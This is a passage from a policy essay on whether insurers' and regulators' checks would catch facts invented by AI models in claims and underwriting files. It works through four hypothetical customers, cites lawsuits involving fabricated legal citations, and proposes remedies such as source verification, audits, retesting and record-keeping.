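The questions about actions and controls are the most relevant to fabrication, because complaints and examinations come after the event. If an agent invents a missed payment and cancels the couple's policy, the couple may not discover the error until the next hailstorm. New York could ask insurers which facts an agent must confirm in the original records before it takes an action that a customer can't easily reverse.

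## Whether a fabricated statement would be caught

Requiring an agent to confirm certain facts before acting would stop some fabricated statements early. Most insurers instead rely on checks that come later or were designed to find other kinds of error. Whether those checks catch a fabricated statement depends a lot on the statement.

### Four constructed cases

The four customers below are hypothetical. Each lives in an American state that has issued the NAIC's AI bulletin and adopted a version of its model claims act.

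- Another car hits a driver's parked car. The insurer's image model correctly prices the repair at $1,200, but it also reports an old crack in the bumper that is not there. The insurer deducts $400 for earlier damage.
- A woman applies for life insurance. Her doctor's report mentions tiredness and weight gain, and the model's summary adds a diagnosis of sleep apnoea that no doctor made. Her premium is $65 a month instead of $50, which costs her $3,600 over a 20-year policy.
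- A pipe bursts while a homeowner is away for six weeks. The denial letter, which a model drafted, cites an exclusion for homes left empty for more than 30 days. Many policies have such a clause, but his doesn't. He loses $9,000.
- A thief takes a laptop from a woman's locked car. The model's summary says that she first described the car as locked and later as unlocked. She never called it unlocked. Fraud investigators take seven weeks to clear her, and the insurer then pays in full.

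### Tests and human review

A validation test uses other people's files, so it cannot catch any of these four statements directly. It can show that the model makes such errors, but only if the test files include cases where those errors could occur. For the driver's case, the insurer would need photographs of cars with new damage and no old damage. For the homeowner's case, it would need policies that lack a common exclusion.

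The driver's estimate might even count as a success in later monitoring, because the repair shop charges $1,200, as the model predicted, and has no reason to mention an old crack on its bill.

An adjuster could rule out the crack by looking at the photographs for a few seconds, if the estimate reaches an adjuster before payment. The sleep apnoea diagnosis is harder to rule out, because the underwriter would have to read through a long medical report to confirm that it isn't there, and it is plausible for a tired patient who has gained weight.

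Experience may hinder the employee who checks the homeowner's letter. Someone who has handled hundreds of burst-pipe claims knows that policies often exclude empty homes, so the sentence looks right. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result, according to NAIC minutes. This employee might have all three and still see no reason to check the policy.

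The fraud investigator is the most likely of these reviewers to find the error, because comparing the claimant's statements is part of her job. But by then the claim has already left the normal queue.

### What the customer can dispute

The letter to the homeowner states the false exclusion openly, but few people know what their policy excludes, so he has to find his policy and read it to refute the statement.

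The driver knows without any document that her bumper had no crack. But she learns about the supposed crack only if the insurer itemises the deduction, and she may decide that $400 is not worth disputing.

The life insurance applicant also knows that nobody has diagnosed her with sleep apnoea, but federal law probably doesn't entitle her to a notice. If the insurer tells her only that the price reflects her "medical history", she has nothing specific to deny. New York's stricter guidance on notices would help her more.

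The theft claimant notices only a delay. Once the money arrives, she has no decision left to appeal.

### What auditors and examiners can find

A discrimination audit could at most reveal a gap between groups in prices, denials or referrals. Someone would still have to find the false statements that caused it.

An examiner might catch the absent exclusion, because examiners routinely compare denial letters with policies. The crack is also easy to check if the photographs are in the file. The theft claim is harder, because the examiner would probably notice the seven-week delay, but the recorded contradiction would seem to justify it. In every case, the insurer must have kept the original documents, and the examiner must happen to choose the file.

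The table gives a rough judgement of how each check would work.

| Check | Old crack | Diagnosis | Exclusion | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation test | Shows the type of error, if test cars have no old damage | Shows the type of error, if testers trace each diagnosis to the report | Shows the type of error, if test policies lack the clause | Shows the type of error, if test statements agree |
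| Explanation | Reveals the crack, if itemised | Reveals the diagnosis, if named | Reveals the exclusion, but it looks genuine | None given |
| Human review | Likely, if anyone looks at the photographs | Unlikely without a full search | Possible, if the employee opens the policy | Likely, but after the referral |
| Discrimination audit | Only as a pattern | Only as a pattern | Only as a pattern | Only as a pattern |
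| Examination | Likely, if the examiner picks the file | Possible, if she also reads the medical report | Likely, if the examiner picks the file | Unlikely, unless she opens both statements |
| Consumer challenge | Possible, if $400 seems worth it | Likely, if she learns of it | Possible, if he reads the policy | Very unlikely |

Several weak checks may not add up to a strong one. Suppose employees open the policy for 30% of denial letters, 10% of customers read their policy and object, and an examiner reads 1% of the denied files. If these checks are independent, the chance that all three miss a false exclusion is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 62%, compared with 63% without the examiner.

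### Who looks for which errors

All four errors hurt the customer, but a model can also invent facts that help the customer. It might report a sprinkler system that a warehouse lacks, or miss an old crack and describe the bumper as previously undamaged. Insurers lose money on those errors, so they have a reason to look for them. They employ reinspectors, auditors and fraud investigators, who can compare thousands of files, while an underpaid customer usually has only one file, and often only part of it.

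If an insurer catches more overpayments than its customers catch underpayments, fabricated statements can favor the insurer even when the model's errors are balanced. Suppose a model invents 1,000 facts a year, of which 500 raise a payment by $1,000 and 500 lower one by the same amount. The insurer finds and corrects 60% of the overpayments, while customers successfully dispute 10% of the underpayments. That leaves 200 overpayments and 450 underpayments, so the insurer is $250,000 better off. This can happen without anyone designing the model to underpay, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

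The problem could grow if the insurer uses the errors it knows about to improve the model. The insurer has found 300 overpayments and only 50 underpayments, so it has six times as many examples of overpayments to use.

Customers do better when a professional shares their interest, as a repair shop does when an estimate leaves out damage. None of the four customers has such a professional. The driver's repair shop gets its $1,200 whether the insurer or the driver pays the last $400, so it has no financial stake in which of them pays.

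### Fabrications that came to light

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an insurer's claims or underwriting model inventing a fact about a customer. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because claim files are private. The documented fabrications in insurance come mostly from lawsuits, where an opponent has the motive and skill to check the other side's filings.

In one such case, an outside law firm representing State Farm in a dispute over a fire-damaged home near Los Angeles cited nonexistent court decisions in its motions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026) records that a lawyer had used a legal AI tool called Irys and had not verified some of the citations. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), and the firm apologised and filed corrected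 versions. The fabrications came from the outside firm and concerned the law rather than the claim, so they are not evidence about State Farm's claims software.

Insurers tend to catch fabrications by the other side. *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith*, part of a series for claims professionals, describes a dispute with the insurer Nippon Life in which a claimant without a lawyer cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that ChatGPT had invented. The citation stayed in the court record until a lawyer on the insurer's side tried to find the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts coverage dispute barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from the case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

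Even an expert reader can be fooled for a while. Invented research from a policyholder's lawyers initially misled a retired federal judge who was overseeing part of an insurance dispute in 2025, according to Law360's *Jacquelyn Jackie Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Company et al* (2024), a case page with later updates.

An invented statement can also surface quickly when many customers receive it and can discuss it with each other. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that a support chatbot at Cursor, a programming software company, told a user about a company policy that didn't exist. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and a co-founder confirmed that the policy was false. But two homeowners who are told about the same false exclusion will probably never meet. An employee could correct the false statement in any of the four cases here, but only after somebody notices it.

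### The case for judging outcomes

The strongest defence of the current rules is that they don't need to mention fabrication, because the law judges what the insurer did to the customer. If the insurer denies a claim under an exclusion that isn't in the policy, it has broken the contract, whether the exclusion came from a language model, an old template or an employee's mistake. The NAIC's Supplement also states that insurers must comply with all insurance laws when AI supports their decisions.

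This approach doesn't become outdated when models change, and an insurer can't escape it by arguing that its software falls outside a definition of AI. It also puts responsibility on the insurer, which chose the tool and holds the file. Some of its duties fit fabrication well. The NAIC's model claims act requires an accurate explanation of a denial, and that duty isn't limited to errors the insurer knew about. The act also requires reasonable standards for investigating claims, and a regulator could argue that an insurer lacks them if nobody ever compares its summaries with the files. Another provision covers settling a claim on the basis of an application that someone materially altered without the customer's knowledge. That might apply if software wrote an invented diagnosis into the application.

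California's action against State Farm's California home insurance company shows that a state can use outcome-based law to act against alleged claims mishandling without any AI rule. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, complaints led the state to examine how the company handled claims. Examiners reviewed 220 claims and found 398 violations in 114 of them, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026). The department doesn't attribute the violations to AI, and State Farm disputes its conclusions.

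Several of the alleged violations closely resemble errors a model might make. The California Department of Insurance's *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026) describes a letter that gave a customer one year to sue when the law allowed two. It also lists seven violations for misrepresenting facts or policy provisions, and 24 for failing to document the amounts accepted or denied or to give the full reasons in writing. The examiners identified the alleged violations without needing to know how the company had written its letters. They prompted the company to reopen some claims, and several customers received more money.

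The potential penalties are also larger than the model act suggests. California allows up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was wilful. For the 398 violations and another 34 that came from complaints, the maximum would be $2.16 million, or $4.32 million if all were wilful. Los Angeles County (2026) has brought a separate suit over the same fires, alleging unfair business practices and seeking restitution as well as penalties.

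Private liability can be even larger. Coverage Opinions, a publication on insurance law, describes a hypothetical insurer that refuses to defend a woman in a lawsuit because ChatGPT cited a court decision that doesn't exist. She can't afford a lawyer, loses by default and agrees to a $2 million settlement. The person who sued her then pursues the insurer for the full $2 million, ten times the policy limit. An insurer concerned about this risk would check its denial letters without waiting for a new rule.

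### Somebody has to notice

The objection is that liability after the event does nothing until somebody discovers the error. The wildfire examination began with many complaints about a highly visible disaster. Its most common findings were also errors that an examiner can see in a file, such as 79 failures to tell customers in time that the company needed longer to decide. An invented fact is harder to notice than a missing letter or a late date because it makes the file look more complete.

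An insurer would also find it much easier to describe fabrications as isolated mistakes if they were rare. State Farm rejected "any suggestion" that it had a general practice of mishandling claims even though examiners found violations in 52% of the claims they reviewed, according to Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California's allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims* (2026). If a model invented a harmful fact in 1% of claims, a sample of 220 would contain about two such errors. The number of errors matters less in states that punish single violations. Claims Journal noted in 2011 that only a few states had adopted the model act's test for higher penalties, which is flagrant and conscious disregard.

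A low chance of detection also weakens the deterrent. If an error saves an insurer an amount *L* and a regulator or customer catches it with probability *q*, the total cost of being caught has to be at least *L*/*q* to cancel the saving. For the driver's $400 and a 5% chance of detection, that is $8,000. If the insurer had to repay the $400 and pay a $5,000 fine, its expected cost would be 5% of $5,400, or $270. Few insurers would deliberately invent cracks to save the remaining $130, but the same calculation applies to how much they gain by preventing accidental errors.

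Customers increasingly have their own AI tools, which could help or hurt them. McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) warns that a policyholder who trusts a chatbot's false "no coverage" answer may never file a claim or contest a wrongful denial. McGuireWoods is a law firm and benefits when people consult lawyers, but the danger is real. If the homeowner asks a chatbot whether policies exclude homes left empty for more than 30 days, it may correctly answer that many do, and he may give up. If he instead uploads his whole policy and asks where the clause is, a good model would probably tell him that it isn't there.

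*How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) argues that consumers who use AI to navigate a claim can end up looking dishonest. If the theft claimant asked a chatbot to write a fuller account of the theft and it added a detail, the investigators would have a real contradiction.

The defence is right about who should be liable, but the objection is valid because liability alone leaves many errors undiscovered. Insurers and regulators need ways to find invented facts without depending on the customer.

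### Checking decisive facts

The most direct remedy is to check every fact that decides the outcome against its original source before the decision takes effect. A fact decides the outcome if the insurer would have decided differently without it. The crack, the diagnosis, the exclusion and the contradiction behind the fraud referral all meet this test.

Checking only the facts behind decisions against the customer takes much less work than checking whole summaries. Suppose 10,000 of an insurer's 100,000 claims end in a denial, a reduced payment or a fraud referral, and each of those decisions depends on three facts. At two minutes per fact, checking them would take 1,000 hours. Comparing all 100,000 summaries with their files, at half an hour each, would take 50,000 hours. The shorter check misses errors in the customer's favour, but insurers already look for those.

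Some of the checks don't need a person. The insurer could require every denial letter to quote the exclusion word for word, and a text search could then look for those words in the customer's current policy. If the search found nothing, the system would hold the letter. For the theft claim, the software could block any referral that doesn't show both statements side by side. A person would still have to look at the driver's photographs, and the underwriter would need a page reference for the diagnosis.

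Checking a statement requires the original source. In two of the known court cases, *Mata v. Avianca* (the 2023 case that McGuireWoods describes) and the Nippon Life dispute, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had fabricated was real and received false confirmation. Today's models might do better, but a model's confirmation of its own output would still be poor evidence.

An insurer also has to know that a check takes place. Brinsa explains in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer in the State Farm dispute wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to the firm's legal database and checked its own citations. A label such as "verified" on a claim summary could mislead an adjuster in the same way. An insurer could test the label by planting a false statement and seeing whether the software flags it.

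Like page citations, this remedy does nothing about omissions.

### Random audits and published error rates

Regulators already publish error rates for simpler mistakes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Florida examinations found Monarch National had left out a statement required by law in 35% of the claims examined, and American Mobile had worded it unlawfully in 148 of 241 claims (61%). Tower Hill Prime paid customers $46,320 in restitution because its adjusters had not followed the terms of the customers' policies. The California Department of Insurance also publishes examination reports, including its *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) on State Farm's wildfire claims.

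A regulator could publish a similar rate for unsupported statements. Insurers would then have a reason to reduce errors that customers never see, and buyers could compare insurers. Published rates work best for common errors. If an examiner found unsupported statements in 2 of 241 files, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3%. A rival with 5 such files might be no worse, so at rates this low a ranking of insurers would mostly reflect chance.

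Publishing a rate as "below 3%" would be more honest. Regulators could also combine several years of data or examine only denied and reduced claims, where harmful fabrications are concentrated. They should choose the files themselves. NAIC's *Section D of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft of sampling guidance for examiners, advises against letting the company select its own sample because it is hard to show that nobody picked convenient files. If insurers measured and published their own rates, the company that searched hardest for errors would look the worst.

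### Retesting and keeping records

Retesting after a model update is more useful if the test files are designed to provoke fabrications. *InsClaimBench* changes particular facts within families of claims. An insurer could instead remove facts, such as the empty-home exclusion from a policy or the diagnosis from a medical report, and see whether the model supplies them anyway.

These files are more likely than ordinary ones to lead the model to invent facts, so a small number can reveal a change between versions. If the old version invents a fact in 2 of 200 such files and the new version does so in 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These rates don't apply to ordinary files. The insurer should also rerun the test when it changes its instructions to the model, since *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* notes that changing a prompt can change the quality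 of the output.

Records help an insurer find related errors after one is discovered, though they don't detect errors by themselves. Suppose the homeowner proves that the exclusion isn't in his policy. If the insurer has kept each letter with its prompt, the model version and the policy passages the model received, it can search for every other customer whose letter cited the same exclusion. Without those records, it can correct only his claim.

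In its *EIOPA Consultation*, the Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that many AI systems may not give strictly reproducible results. It asked EIOPA to clarify whether insurers must achieve reproducibility or only make a reasonable effort. The answer matters less for catching invented facts if the insurer saves the original output. The association also wanted record-keeping to be proportionate, partly because storing large amounts of data harms the environment. Text prompts and summaries, however, take up little space compared with photographs.

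Some existing rules may require these records. California insurers have to keep documents, notes and work papers in enough detail to reconstruct the events in a claim, and three of the violations alleged against State Farm were failures to do so. If an adjuster relied on a summary, a regulator could reasonably treat it as a work paper.

The law firm Cohen Ziffer advises policyholders in lawsuits to request the data used to train an insurer's AI, according to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*. Training data might show that a tool was built to lower payments. The prompt and the retrieved passages would be more useful to the homeowner, because they would show whether the model ever received the text of any exclusion for empty homes.

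Corrections must also reach every copy of the error. Imsirovic told regulators that some systems now carry information from one task to the next, which raises the question of whether an insurer can correct or delete the stored information. If an employee removes the false sleep apnoea diagnosis from the life insurance applicant's file but the system still stores it, it could reappear when she next applies.

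### Duties to report errors

An insurer that discovers a fabricated statement could be required to tell the affected customer, look for similar cases and report the number of cases to its regulator. The Supplement includes questions about errors and complaints, but it does not require insurers to report them unless asked.

The Actuarial Association of Europe separates redress for customers from internal feedback that improves the model. An insurer could pay the homeowner his $9,000 and leave the prompt unchanged, or fix the prompt and never contact the people who had already received the false exclusion. A reporting duty should cover both redress and feedback. In 2026, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, sponsored a bill that would require restitution to policyholders as part of a wider reform of disaster claims, although it isn't aimed at AI.

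A reporting threshold based on the number of affected customers would be harder to avoid than one based on dollars. The judge in the State Farm dispute over fake citations fined the lawyer $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Insurers could similarly stay under a dollar threshold by settling individual errors for slightly less. A dollar threshold would also miss the driver's $400, even if the same model had invented cracks for thousands of other drivers.

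A reporting duty could also discourage insurers from looking for errors, because a company that never compares its summaries with the files has nothing to report. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring a minimum number of checks and by treating errors more leniently when the insurer finds them itself and repays the customers. Some insurers would escape fines they deserved, but the homeowner would gain more from a letter admitting the mistake and enclosing $9,000 than from a fine he may never hear about.
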